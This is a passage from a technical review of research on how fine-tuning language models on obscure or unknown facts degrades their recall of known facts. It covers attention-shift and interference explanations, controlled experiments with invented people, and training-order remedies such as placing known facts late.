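Ghosal and colleagues first pre-trained a transformer from scratch on an artificial language in which each fact is a sequence of three tokens, one each for the subject, relation and answer. A few subjects came up very often and most came up rarely, as in real text. For fine-tuning, they replaced each relation's token with its own new prompt token, which stood in for the question's wording. The model had to learn to treat each new token like the one it replaced.

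Every fact in the fine-tuning and test data had occurred in pre-training, and the model could complete all of them in the original format, so they would all count as known facts by the standard used for real models. Yet fine-tuning on the most popular subjects gave about 10% higher accuracy than fine-tuning on the least popular ones. The difference doubled when the test set grew from the most popular 5% of subjects to the most popular 10%.

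The difference largely disappeared when Ghosal and colleagues made the subjects' frequencies in the pre-training data more equal. It also shrank when they pre-trained for longer, so that even the rare facts appeared many times. How strongly the model had stored a fact therefore mattered, beyond whether it could produce the fact. Gekhman and colleagues' results on a real model agree with this, since training on WeaklyKnown facts also lowered accuracy on the best-known ones.

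### How attention moves away from the subject

To explain the result, Ghosal and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single attention layer. It receives two tokens, the subject and the prompt token, and gives each possible answer *y* the score

score(*y*) = *a* · *u*(*y*) + (1 − *a*) · *v*(*y*).

Here *u*(*y*) is the support that the subject token gives to answer *y*, and *v*(*y*) is the support from the prompt token. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the attention on the subject. One weight matrix stores the associations *u* and *v*, and another sets *a*. The model picks the answer with the highest score.

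The *salience* of a fact, *S*, is the subject's support for the correct answer, *u*(correct). It depends only on the subject because the prompt token is new in fine-tuning and carries no knowledge from pre-training. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that a fact's minimum salience grows in proportion to how often the fact occurs in pre-training, under some limits on the size of the weights and on how often the subject occurs in other facts.

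Suppose, to simplify, that the subject supports only the correct answer, with strength *S*, and the prompt token supports only a generic answer, with strength *g*. The correct answer scores *a* · *S* and the generic one (1 − *a*) · *g*, so the model answers correctly as long as

*a* > *g* / (*S* + *g*).

With *g* = 3, the model needs attention above 1/3 to give the right answer for a fact of salience 6, and above 0.6 for a fact of salience 2.

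| Attention on the subject | Generic answer | Correct answer, *S* = 6 | Correct answer, *S* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.2 (right) | 1.4 (right) |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 (right) | 1.0 (wrong) |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 (wrong) | 0.6 (wrong) |

The stored associations are the same in every row. A change in attention alone makes the model lose the weakly stored fact first and then the strongly stored one.

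Fine-tuning changes attention in whichever direction lowers the loss. For a training example with target answer *t*, Ghosal and colleagues define the relevance of each token:

subject relevance = *u*(*t*) − ∑ *p*(*y*) *u*(*y*)

relation relevance = *v*(*t*) − ∑ *p*(*y*) *v*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability the model currently gives answer *y*. A token is relevant if it supports the target more than it supports the answers the model already favors. The change in attention to the subject is proportional to subject relevance minus relation relevance, so attention to the subject increases when this difference is positive and decreases when it is negative.

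Suppose the target of a training question is the generic answer, as with Wallock the actor. The prompt token supports "actor" with strength 3, the subject token supports it with strength *S* (the subject's salience), and neither token supports any other answer. If the model currently gives "actor" a probability of 0.5, subject relevance is 0.5 × *S* and relation relevance is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. For a famous actor with a salience of 6, subject relevance is 1.5 higher than relation relevance, so training raises attention to the subject. For an obscure actor with a salience of 2, it is 0.5 lower, so training reduces attention to the subject.

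The effect spreads to other subjects because of the way the layer computes attention. It gives the subject token a number *k*ₛ and the prompt token a number *k*ₚ, and sets

*a* = exp(*k*ₛ) / (exp(*k*ₛ) + exp(*k*ₚ)).

Every subject has its own *k*ₛ, but all questions about the same relation share *k*ₚ, so when training on Wallock raises *k*ₚ, attention to the subject falls in every question about an occupation. If *k*ₛ and *k*ₚ both start at 0, attention to the subject starts at 0.5. If training on many obscure actors then raises *k*ₚ to 1, attention falls to 0.27, even for a person who never appeared in the fine-tuning data. In the example above, that is low enough for the model to lose a fact of salience 6. Training on well-known actors lowers *k*ₚ, which raises attention to every subject.

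The equations also show that low salience causes damage only when the shortcut lowers the loss, which requires the generic answer to be right, or at least better than whatever the unfamiliar name suggests. If an obscure person is a glassblower and the prompt token supports "actor", relying on the prompt token makes the correct answer less likely. Training on this example therefore raises attention to the subject, as long as the subject token supports no wrong answer. The mechanism is less convincing for relations such as spouses and capitals, which Gekhman and colleagues included in their training data, because few of those questions share an answer.

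However, the one-layer model weakens the objection that, under the strong reading, a general bypass should appear early in training. In a numerical run, attention barely changed until the model had learned all the facts. It then shifted until the model ignored the subject almost completely, and accuracy fell steeply. But the delay arose because the associations *u* and *v* started near zero, whereas they start large in a pre-trained model.

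Real questions contain many more tokens. Ghosal and colleagues note that the shared effect occurs whenever the last token of the prompt is not specific to the subject. Questions about different relations often end in the same token, such as a question mark, so some of the shift could carry over between them. That would fit the smaller damage that Gekhman and colleagues found on relations absent from training.

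Under this account, the effect should fade as test questions become less like the training questions. Consistent with this, *From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on either known or unknown facts from EntityQuestions. At early stopping, the model trained on known facts was 12 points more accurate than the one trained on unknown facts on test questions from EntityQuestions, but only 1 point more accurate on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The interference account could also explain this if the model's representations of subjects are less similar between the two datasets than within EntityQuestions.

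### Tests on real models

Popular and obscure subjects usually differ in more than popularity. For example, they may have different occupations or come from different countries. To remove such differences, Ghosal and colleagues built PopQA-Controlled from PopQA, a collection of questions about entities of widely varying popularity. They took three relations (country, sport and occupation) and kept only the training questions with the most common answer to each (USA, soccer and actor). They split these questions into two halves, one with more popular subjects and one with less popular subjects.

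| Question | Answer | Popularity of the more popular subject | Popularity of the less popular subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what country is …? | USA | Chrysler: 55,586 | Robinson: 142 |
| What sport does … play? | Soccer | Matty Blair: 50,643 | Patrick Edema: 46 |
| What is …'s occupation? | Actor | Vanessa Angel: 157,667 | Edwin Wallock: 68 |

Both halves therefore teach the same three answers to the same three kinds of question. The test questions have other answers, so a model that learned to answer "actor" regardless of the name would get them wrong.

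The model trained on popular subjects answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly, while the model trained on obscure subjects answered 37.4% correctly. The relations and answers were the same, so they cannot explain the 7-point difference. The shortcut works unusually well in this training data because the generic answer is correct in every example, so a data set with more varied answers might produce a smaller effect.

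Without fine-tuning, the model scored 20.1% when asked the questions directly. So even training on obscure subjects nearly doubled its accuracy, presumably because it taught the model to answer in the right format. The experiment shows that training on obscure subjects brings out less knowledge than training on popular ones, but it doesn't measure the loss of known answers. The simulation is better evidence of that loss, since all of its test facts were retrievable beforehand.

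The two models did about equally well on the most popular 20% of test questions, and the gap between them widened as Ghosal and colleagues added less popular ones. The one-layer model predicts this pattern, because a small loss of attention makes a model lose weakly stored facts first. If a model simply did best on questions resembling its training data, training on popular subjects should have helped most with popular test questions.

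This seems to contradict the founding experiment, in which accuracy fell furthest on the HighlyKnown facts. But Ghosal and colleagues chose their training settings, including when to stop, by accuracy on separate validation questions, so their results are closer to Gekhman and colleagues' results at early stopping. The table compares two models from the founding experiment, one trained only on HighlyKnown facts and the other only on Unknown facts.

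| Test questions | Advantage of HighlyKnown training at early stopping | Advantage at convergence |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 3.1 points | 42.6 points |
| MaybeKnown | 7.2 points | 22.2 points |

At early stopping, the choice of training facts matters more for the less well-known test facts, as Ghosal and colleagues would predict. By convergence, it matters more for the best-known ones. A modest shift of attention away from the subject could explain the early pattern but not the later one. Either attention to the subject must fall so far that salience no longer protects the best-known facts, or something else damages them while the model memorises the new facts.

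Ghosal and colleagues repeated the comparison on ordinary question sets with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Training on the more popular half of the examples beat training on the less popular half by about 6 points on PopQA and 4 points on EntityQuestions. In both sets, the gap was again wider on test questions that were not among the most popular. Training on the popular half alone worked about as well as training on the full set, or better.

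Ghosal and colleagues sorted history questions from MMLU by the pre-trained model's own loss, a direct measure of familiarity, rather than by popularity. Llama scored 61.4% on history questions after training on the most familiar examples, 58.8% after training on all of them and 55.6% after training on the least familiar. The pattern seen with popularity can therefore also appear with a direct measure of familiarity.

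Training on a randomly chosen half of the PopQA or EntityQuestions data worked almost as well as training on the popular half, and much better than training on the obscure half. The random half contains many obscure subjects, so these do little harm alongside popular ones. In the one-layer model, training on popular subjects raises attention to every subject, which also explains this result. For the same reason, Ghosal and colleagues suggest training on popular facts first.

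They also looked directly for the shift in attention. For each PopQA-Controlled test question, they took the highest attention from the prompt's last token to any token of the subject's name, and averaged it over the attention heads in each layer. After the first few layers, the Llama model trained on obscure subjects attended clearly less to the subject than the model trained on popular ones.

The measure comes from *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), which studied Llama 2 models without this fine-tuning. The researchers could predict a basketball player's popularity from attention alone, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 between predicted and actual values. Stronger attention to the subject also went with more correct answers. Low attention to a subject is therefore an ordinary sign that a model knows little about it.

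Ghosal and colleagues asked both fine-tuned models the same questions, so the difference in attention must come from the fine-tuning. But that difference could be a by-product of damage elsewhere in the network, and other attention measurements conflict with the idea that the damage is in attention. A stronger test would restore the damaged model's attention and check whether it gives the right answers again.

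### Popularity and being known

In the one-layer model, popularity matters only because frequent mentions raise salience. Nobody can measure salience directly in a large model, so Ghosal and colleagues used the subject's Wikipedia page count to estimate how often it appeared in the pre-training data, and treated that frequency as a guide to how strongly the model had stored the fact.

Both steps are inexact. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia and recorded every entity mentioned in every passage. The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the subject's page views did. A celebrity's birthplace may appear in thousands of articles and their religion in hardly any, but the celebrity's page views are the same for both facts.

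Another problem with EntityQuestions is that many of its obscure subjects contain the answer in their names, as *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) points out. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille. Splitting the questions by popularity puts these easy ones in the obscure half.

This may help explain why sorting EntityQuestions by what the model knows had a larger effect than sorting it by popularity. Gong and colleagues found a 12-point difference when sorting by knowledge, while Ghosal and colleagues found a 4-point difference when sorting by popularity. On PopQA, both methods gave a difference of about 6 points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and training procedures.

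Testing whether popularity matters beyond how well a fact is known would require varying popularity while holding knowledge constant. For instance, an experiment could train one model on MaybeKnown facts about famous subjects and another on MaybeKnown facts about obscure ones. Ghosal and colleagues did not do this. Their simulation shows that dividing facts into known and unknown is too coarse, but a finer measure of knowledge might make popularity unnecessary as an explanation.

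Training on moderately well-known facts can work better than training on the best-known ones. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) sorted training questions by how well the model had mastered them. With 1,920 examples, Llama 3 8B was 12.06 points less accurate after training on the least-mastered questions than after training on those from a middle level. But training on the best-mastered questions gave poorer results on the least-mastered test questions, and the middle level was best overall. In the founding experiment, too, MaybeKnown facts made better training data than HighlyKnown ones.

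This is compatible with the one-layer model, although it seems to conflict with the advantage of popular subjects. In the example of the actors, the change in attention is proportional to (1 − *p*) × (*S* − 3), where *p* is the probability that the model already gives to the target and *S* is the salience. This product is only 0.03 for a salience of 6 and a probability of 0.99, but 0.4 for a salience of 4 and a probability of 0.6. The model has almost nothing left to learn from the best-known facts, so they do little to strengthen attention to the subject. The popular half of a real data set probably also contains many facts like the second example, which strengthen it more.

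### Which known facts does the model lose?

Popularity could also affect which facts a model loses, but the evidence is mixed. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 2 to 31 billion parameters to replace a true answer with a false one, such as Lyon for the capital of France. They then retested facts that the model had answered correctly before and that were linked to the changed fact through shared entities. All four models lost facts with popular answers more often than facts with obscure answers.

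These results contradict each other less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues trained on falsehoods that conflict with stored knowledge, whereas Ghosal and colleagues trained on true facts. Zhang and colleagues also measured the popularity of the answer instead of the subject, by counting the facts in their collection that share that answer. This count correlates only weakly with Wikipedia page views (0.26).

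A popular answer such as "United States" may get much of its score from the type of question, which the one-layer model represents with the term (1 − *a*) · *v*(*y*). If so, some answers counted as known were partly good guesses. Training that changes the model's usual guess could make many of these answers wrong at once, even if the model's knowledge of the subjects stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

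Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, found no clear effect of popularity in either direction. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 20 epochs on the identifiers of 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, and held out another 400 terms. The identifier of "mitochondrion", for example, is GO:0005739. Before training, the model knew 43 of the 800 identifiers, and it got 24 of those wrong at least once during training.

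They then tested what predicted these errors. A hazard ratio below 1 means that mappings with the property went wrong at a lower rate, and a ratio above 1 means a higher rate. For the three popularity measures, the ratio compares mappings one standard deviation apart.

| Possible predictor | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Term was in the training set | 0.10 | 0.03–0.32 |
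| Latent knowledge (right at least once in 50 samples) | 0.86 | 0.16–4.65 |
| Number of gene annotations | 0.62 | 0.27–1.42 |
| Frequency of the identifier in research papers | 0.33 | 0.10–1.16 |
| Frequency of the term in research papers | 1.04 | 0.60–1.80 |

Being in the training set was the only factor that clearly protected a mapping from being lost, as expected, since training kept repeating the right answer. Neither popularity nor latent knowledge predicted which mappings the model would lose, although latent knowledge had strongly predicted how fast it learned new mappings from a similar medical vocabulary.

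With only 24 errors and five possible predictors, however, the study could have detected only very large effects. The interval for latent knowledge runs from a sixfold reduction in risk to a more than fourfold increase. Measured latent knowledge probably also varied little, because the model's first-choice identifier will usually appear at least once in 50 samples. The estimate for identifier frequency suggests that popularity protects a mapping, as Ghosal and colleagues would expect, but the interval is also compatible with no effect. Only 21 of the 43 mappings were held-out known facts, and a single error in 20 epochs counted as a loss even if the model later recovered the answer.

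The task is also a poor test of whether the model learns to ignore the subject. Every term has its own identifier, so a generic answer can be right for at most one training question, and ignoring the subject would do little to improve the model's answers in training. Some of the 24 errors may therefore have a different cause from the one Ghosal and colleagues describe.

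## The mix and order of known and unknown facts

Ghosal and colleagues found that obscure subjects do little harm when the training data also includes popular ones. The other part of the data-dependence account holds, more generally, that the same unknown facts do more or less damage depending on which known facts the model trains on with them and which facts come last.

### Deciding in advance what a model knows

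Dang and colleagues tested this with 3,000 invented people. They gave each an English first name and a Chinese surname (Darreus Hsiao, for example), a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They then continued pre-training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on short biographies of 2,000 of these people.

- For 1,000 people, the model trained on 50 differently worded versions of the biography. These people supplied the known facts for fine-tuning.
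- For another 1,000, it trained on between 5 and 50 versions. These people supplied the held-out known facts for testing.
- The last 1,000 never appeared in pre-training and supplied the unknown facts.

Here, a known fact is one the model has trained on, whether or not it has produced the fact in a test such as SliCK. Even after fine-tuning only on known facts, the model answered just 44–65% of the test questions. Dang and colleagues therefore measured damage by comparing fine-tuned models with each other.

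They trained the baseline model on known facts of all four types. For each variant, they replaced the facts of only one type with facts about unknown people. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the baseline first. The third column is calculated from the individual scores.

| Type with only unknown facts | Accuracy on that type | Average change on the other three types | Accuracy on real-world questions |
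|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 → 25.2 | −1.7 points | 19.9 → 17.9 |
| Death year | 65.0 → 32.2 | −1.7 points | 19.9 → 16.8 |
| Major | 51.9 → 24.4 | −1.0 points | 19.9 → 16.5 |
| University | 44.2 → 17.9 | −1.6 points | 19.9 → 14.3 |

Each variant lost about half or more of its right answers on the type with unknown facts and almost none on the other types, for which the training data still contained known examples. The variants lost 10–28% of their right answers on the real-world questions from EntityQuestions, for which the training data had no such examples. These losses are hard to interpret because the baseline got only a fifth of the real-world questions right, even though Dang and colleagues had picked ones that the original model could answer under at least some prompts. The model had probably lost many of these answers for some other reason.

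The effect on the same type recurs elsewhere. With real facts from EntityQuestions, the model lost 37% of its right answers on the affected type. Llama 3.2 1B lost 50% on the invented people, Qwen 2.5 32B lost 74% and Qwen 3 8B lost 81%. (The two larger models trained for fewer epochs at a lower learning rate, so these figures don't show that size makes a model more vulnerable.)

The damage came earlier than in the founding experiment, where it appeared late, as the model memorised the unknown facts. Here the model had lost 52% of its right answers on the affected type after one epoch, 53% after five and 49% after twenty. It had memorised about half of the unknown facts after three epochs and over 95% after twenty, so nearly doubling the number of new facts it stored did not add to the damage. The interference account does not easily explain this. The damage may have come early because a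 model stores a fact less firmly from a few dozen biographies than it stores a famous fact from ordinary pre-training, and Ghosal and colleagues' one-layer model loses weakly stored facts first.

Moving the new facts out of SFT did not avoid the problem either. When Dang and colleagues put the question-answer pairs into a further round of pre-training, unknown birth years lowered accuracy on known ones from 65.5% to 56.0%. When they also updated the weights after every example instead of every 16, the unknown birth years lowered that accuracy from 41.9% to 1.9%. They suspect that the number of updates determines how bad the damage is.

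### Question types without a single known example

In the original experiment, Gekhman and colleagues gave every relation the same share of unknown facts, so their results can't show whether the spread of unknown facts across relations matters. Dang and colleagues varied this spread by replacing 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the facts of one type with unknown ones. They either kept the remaining known facts of that type or removed them.

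If 20% of the birth years are unknown and each person supplies one question per type, the first version has 200 unknown birth years, 800 known ones and 3,000 known facts of other types. The second has the same unknown birth years and the same facts of other types, but no known birth years. Unknown facts make up 5% of the first training set and about 6% of the second, so a rule based on their overall share would predict nearly the same damage from both.

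The second version, which removed the known facts, did worse throughout. Its accuracy on the affected type fell almost in a straight line as the number of unknown facts grew, and its accuracy on the real-world questions dropped sharply with the first few unknown facts and then levelled off. When the known facts were kept, accuracy declined slowly at first and steeply only once most facts of the affected type were unknown.

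Dang and colleagues conclude that having all the facts of one type be unknown matters more than the overall share of unknown facts. Filtering is therefore riskier than it looks, because a filter that removes 95% of the unknown facts can still leave a type in which every remaining fact is unknown. The conclusion also fits the original results, in which training on unknown facts alone did more damage than a linear trend predicts.

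The comparison lacks a control model trained without any birth years, so it can't rule out that some of the damage comes from the missing known examples, which would have taught the model how to answer birth-year questions from a biography. The nearly straight decline suggests that this is a small part of the effect, because a model that only lacked practice would do badly from the start instead of getting steadily worse.

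Including known facts of the same type in the training data does not fully protect a model's accuracy on other facts it knows. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 8,000 well-known and 8,000 unknown facts of the same relations. Accuracy on held-out known facts reached 93% within the first two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown half. Accuracy stayed stable when they trained on the known half alone.

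### Damage that follows the wording of a question

Dang and colleagues also wrote twelve reasoning tasks, three for each type of fact. One task asks for the year of the tenth anniversary of a person's death. The target answer states the death year and then adds ten, so training on unknown people also teaches the model new facts. As before, they replaced the people in one task with unknown ones and kept everything else the same.

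Accuracy on the task with unknown people fell by 31 points on average, and from 67.7% to 9.1% when the task was to name a tenth anniversary. Accuracy on the other two tasks about the same type of fact never changed by more than 2.3 points. The model that scored 9.1% on tenth anniversaries still answered 66.9% of direct questions about death years correctly, compared with 66.5% for the baseline. Its accuracy at adding up the digits of a death year fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 69.2%.

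So this model still had the death years and could use them, except to answer one kind of question. If the new death years had overwritten the old ones, the model should have done worse on every question about death years. But it was still training on known people in the other tasks, which may have protected its performance on those tasks.

Direct questions suffered more on average than the other reasoning tasks, even though the reasoning tasks seem more closely related to each other. Dang and colleagues attribute this to shared wording. They found that the task with unknown people contained 73% of the tokens in direct questions about the same type of fact, 70% of those in direct questions about other types, and only 59–62% of those in other reasoning tasks.

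This evidence is thin. Most of the average loss on same-type direct questions comes from questions about majors, where two of the three reasoning tasks lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 15.7% and 19.0%. A task about birth years also lowered it to 16.5%, so accuracy on majors may just be unstable. In five of the twelve cases, accuracy on the matching direct questions rose slightly.

For a better test, Dang and colleagues wrote variants of each task that separate wording from meaning. "Is the number of Hakam Cheng's birth year an even number?" has almost the same words as the original question about odd numbers but the opposite meaning. Another variant keeps the meaning but changes the words, asking whether the year "can be classified under the category of odd values". In the version published in 2026, they conclude that the damage spreads through similar wording. This fits the one-layer model,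 in which questions that share words also share the shift in attention.

### A few known facts at the end of training

If known facts protect the model, their place in the training order may matter. Dang and colleagues tested this on the worst case, in which nearly all of the training data are unknown facts of all four types. Their method, KnownPatch, puts a small set of known facts, making up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data, at the end of training. They compared it with a model trained on the same data in random order and another trained on a dataset of the same size containing only known facts.

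The models trained on known facts last beat the shuffled ones at every share of known facts. With 5% known facts, the model recovered a substantial part of the accuracy that the shuffled model had lost, and with 20% it came very close to the model trained only on known facts. On the real-world questions, the model with 5% nearly matched the one trained only on known facts, and the model with 20% beat it.

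The late examples do not include the test people, so the model cannot have relearned those people's facts from them. The model also improved on types of fact that the late examples left out. For instance, it answered birth-year questions much better than after shuffled training even when the late examples contained no birth years. The late examples also increased the model's attention to the person's name.

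The shuffled model saw the same facts, so the order made the difference. Dang and colleagues showed that putting known facts late in training is better than mixing them with unknown ones. They did not test whether putting known facts at the beginning, where Ghosal and colleagues suggested putting popular ones, would be better still.

*Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) offers less evidence on order than its title suggests. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on MaybeKnown facts, sorted all the facts again, and then trained it on those that were now MaybeKnown, along with a fifth of the HighlyKnown ones. The second stage raised test accuracy from 33.0% to 33.8%, and from 85.0% to 86.9% on the facts the model had originally known best. Without the HighlyKnown facts, these final accuracies were only 0.2 and 0.4 points lower. The researchers did not try the stages in reverse, so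 the gains could come from the additional data rather than the order.

Their first stage is more informative because it contained no unknown facts, yet the model's recall of known facts still got worse. Of 34,426 HighlyKnown facts, 3,192 dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown after this stage, whereas none did when the researchers repeated the test on the original model. For Llama 3 8B, only 381 of 34,739 HighlyKnown facts dropped after the first stage.

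### Random words and generic text

Data other than known facts can also protect stored facts. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it knew them all, then trained it on a second dataset and tested it on the first. When the first set came from TriviaQA, the model still answered 39.8% of it correctly after training on a second set of facts, and 57.9% after training on code, mathematics or chat instead.

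They then added other text to one or both stages, with two examples for every fact. This text was either random sequences of words or passages from a large collection of web documents, and it did not overlap with the facts. The table shows the percentage of the first set of facts that the model retained, averaged over four choices of the second set.

| Text added | Random key-value pairs | PopQA facts | TriviaQA facts |
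|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 47.0 | 39.8 |
| Random words in stage 1 | 28.8 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Generic text in stage 1 | 8.4 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| Random words in stage 2 | 2.1 | 31.2 | 22.3 |
| Generic text in stage 2 | 27.8 | 86.4 | 90.6 |
| Random words in stage 1, generic text in stage 2 | 53.2 | 84.9 | 88.9 |

Adding the same generic text to the second set of facts more than doubled the number of TriviaQA facts the model retained, while adding it to the first set cut that number by more than three quarters. On the key-value pairs, the combination in the last row also beat the usual remedy, replay, which repeats some of the old facts in the second stage. Replaying 10% of them brought accuracy to 41.6%. The benefit was less consistent for Mistral 7B, which forgot fewer of the PopQA and TriviaQA facts to begin with.

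To explain the pattern, Chen and colleagues approximate how one step of training on a second dataset *B* changes the loss on the first dataset *A*:

change in *L*_A ≈ −*η* · (∇*L*_A · ∇*L*_B).

Here *η* is the learning rate, and the gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. In a model with two weights, suppose ∇*L*_A is (1, 0), ∇*L*_B is (−2, 1) and *η* is 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is −2, so the loss on *A* rises by 0.2 and the model forgets. If adding generic text changes ∇*L*_B to (1, 1), the dot product is 1 and the loss on *A* falls by 0.1.

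This approximation describes what useful text has to do, but it does not explain why web documents do it in the second stage and random words do it in the first. It is also a rough guide to this experiment, because the gradient on *A* is close to zero once a model has fully learned *A*, so the approximation predicts almost no change.

The study also differs from the others in that the model loses facts it had just learned in fine-tuning, rather than facts from pre-training. The model may forget these newer facts more easily.

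### The same examples in a different order

The cleanest tests of order hold every example fixed. Two studies from 2026 did so, though neither used known and unknown facts.

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model on worked solutions sorted by perplexity, which is high when the model gives a text low probability. Before this training, the model scored about 69 on AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems. Afterwards it scored 55.8 when each epoch went from unfamiliar (high-perplexity) to familiar solutions, 39.5 when the order was random, and 24.3 when the familiar solutions came first. This matches Dang and colleagues' result and adds the reversed order, which was missing there, but it concerns ways of reasoning instead of facts. Some answers ran on until they were cut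 off, 7.3% after random ordering and 0.3% after ending on familiar solutions, which explains only part of the 16-point gap between those two orders.

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, trained Qwen 3 models on two kinds of task, one after the other, in both orders. In one pair, the 4B model scored 9.55 points higher on a third task when definitions came after critiques of research methods than when they came before. The effect was about as large at two other model sizes. However, the researchers had correctly predicted the better order for only this pair out of five. Three pairs showed no clear effect, and in the other the predicted order did 5.5 points worse. Order can therefore matter a great deal, but it is not always better to put the more helpful material last.

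The effect in the first pair grew to 15.12 points when the learning rate stayed constant. The learning rate normally declines towards zero during training, so the last examples change the weights least. Under the common cosine schedule, the last fifth of the steps accounts for only about 1.3% of the learning rate summed over the whole run, so known facts that come late could change the weights only slightly. Comparing their effect with and without the decline would show how much the weights need to change to produce it.

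### Repair, masking or a change of format

The accounts predict different effects from training on known facts last. The *capacity account* holds that new facts displace old ones because the model has limited room. The known facts are already stored, so training on them frees no room, and the model should not recover the held-out facts it lost. Their recovery is evidence against this account, at least for training sets of a few thousand facts.

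Under the strong reading of the disposition account, known facts seen late in training reward the model for using what it has stored. The model should then also recover on types of question that the late examples leave out, and it did. But the late examples still reward an answer every time, so the model should keep making up answers about people it never knew. Dang and colleagues did not test this. The attention explanation predicts the same recovery, but also that it should be strongest for questions worded like the late examples.

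The interference account can explain the recovery only if training on some known people pushes the weights back in a direction that also helps with other known people. In that case, the model should also lose some of the new facts. Testing the model on the new facts just before and just after the late examples would show whether it does.

If scores improve after the model sees known facts late in training, those facts may have repaired the path from a name to the stored fact about it, or they may have masked damage that is still there. If the damage is still there, a little further training on unrelated data should bring the errors back much faster than they first appeared.

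Or the model may have known the answers all along but given them in a form that the scoring rejects. In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the same problems written in two incompatible but equally correct conventions and changed only the arrangement. The share of answers in one convention ranged from 4% to 87%, while the total number of correct answers in either convention stayed within 9.7%. A test that accepts only one convention would have recorded this shift as a large gain or loss of ability.

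A change of format is unlikely to explain the recovery on the invented people, because the known and unknown examples have the same format, a question about a birth year followed by a year, and the shuffled model also trained on both. A change of format could explain more of the recovery on the real-world questions, where the baseline did so poorly, and more of the forgetting in the two-stage experiments. In those experiments, the model kept only 9.4% of its TriviaQA facts after training on school mathematics problems, which teach few facts and mainly a different way of answering. It kept more after training on most of the second sets of facts.

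## New facts disturb stored facts about similar subjects

Neural networks tend to lose what they have learned when they train on something new. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace it from early networks through image classifiers to language models. Old and new knowledge share the same weights, so a change that improves the answer to a new question can make the answer to an old one worse. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the same problem causes models to lose individual known answers during SFT.

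Their interference account has three premises:

1. The model stores a fact as a link from a key, its internal representation of the subject, to an answer.
2. The keys of different subjects are not orthogonal (at right angles to each other), so they overlap.
3. Training on a new fact changes the output for its own key and, to a lesser extent, for every key that overlaps with it.

If the premises hold, a model that learns that an invented town is in Greece becomes slightly more likely to place other towns in Greece, especially towns it represents similarly. This can happen even if the model's tendency to answer doesn't change and its weights still have plenty of room for new facts.

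### One new town and Milan

Kaplan and colleagues derive the effect in an associative memory, a simple model of factual recall in which a single matrix holds all the facts. Every subject *x* has a key vector *k*(*x*), and every possible answer *y* has a vector *u*(*y*). The matrix is a sum over the stored facts,

*W* = ∑ₓ *u*(answer for *x*) *k*(*x*)ᵀ,

in which each term links one key to one answer. When asked about *x*, the memory computes

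score(*y*, *x*) = *u*(*y*)ᵀ *W* *k*(*x*)

for every candidate answer and returns the one with the highest score.

Now suppose that training adds a fact with subject *x* and answer *a*. One step on the cross-entropy loss changes the matrix by

Δ*W* = *η* (*u*(*a*) − *ū*) *k*(*x*)ᵀ.

Here *η* is the learning rate and *ū* is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the memory currently gives them. The change is a rank-one matrix (one column multiplied by one row), like each term of *W*, so the new fact enters the memory in the same form as the old ones.

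For a stored fact about another subject *h*, the step has the effect

change in score(*y*, *h*) = *η* *u*(*y*) · (*u*(*a*) − *ū*) × *k*(*x*) · *k*(*h*).

The factor before the multiplication sign, the answer part, gives the strength of the push towards or away from each answer. The factor after it, the key overlap, determines how much of this push reaches *h*. For keys of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them.

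Suppose a memory has two possible answers, Italy = (1, 0) and Greece = (0, 1), and stores one fact, that Milan is in Italy. Milan's key is (1, 0), so Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. The new fact is that Bergadena, a town Kaplan and colleagues made up by joining parts of "Bergamo" and "Pasadena", is in Greece. Its key is (0.8, 0.6), which has an overlap of 0.8 with Milan's.

Before training, Bergadena scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, which gives Italy a probability of 0.69 and Greece 0.31. The average answer vector *ū* is therefore (0.69, 0.31), and *u*(Greece) − *ū* is (−0.69, 0.69). With a learning rate of 1, one step lowers Bergadena's score for Italy by 0.69 and raises its score for Greece by the same amount. Milan's scores change by 0.8 times as much, or about 0.55, which is enough to change its answer to Greece.

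If the new subject is instead a random identifier such as Loc_fcfb46ee, with the key (0.1, 0.995), its overlap with Milan is only 0.1.

| New subject | Overlap with Milan | Push from Italy to Greece | New subject afterwards (Italy, Greece) | Milan afterwards (Italy, Greece) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergadena | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.11, 0.69 | 0.45, 0.55 (wrong) |
| Loc_fcfb46ee | 0.1 | 0.52 | −0.42, 0.52 | 0.95, 0.05 (right) |

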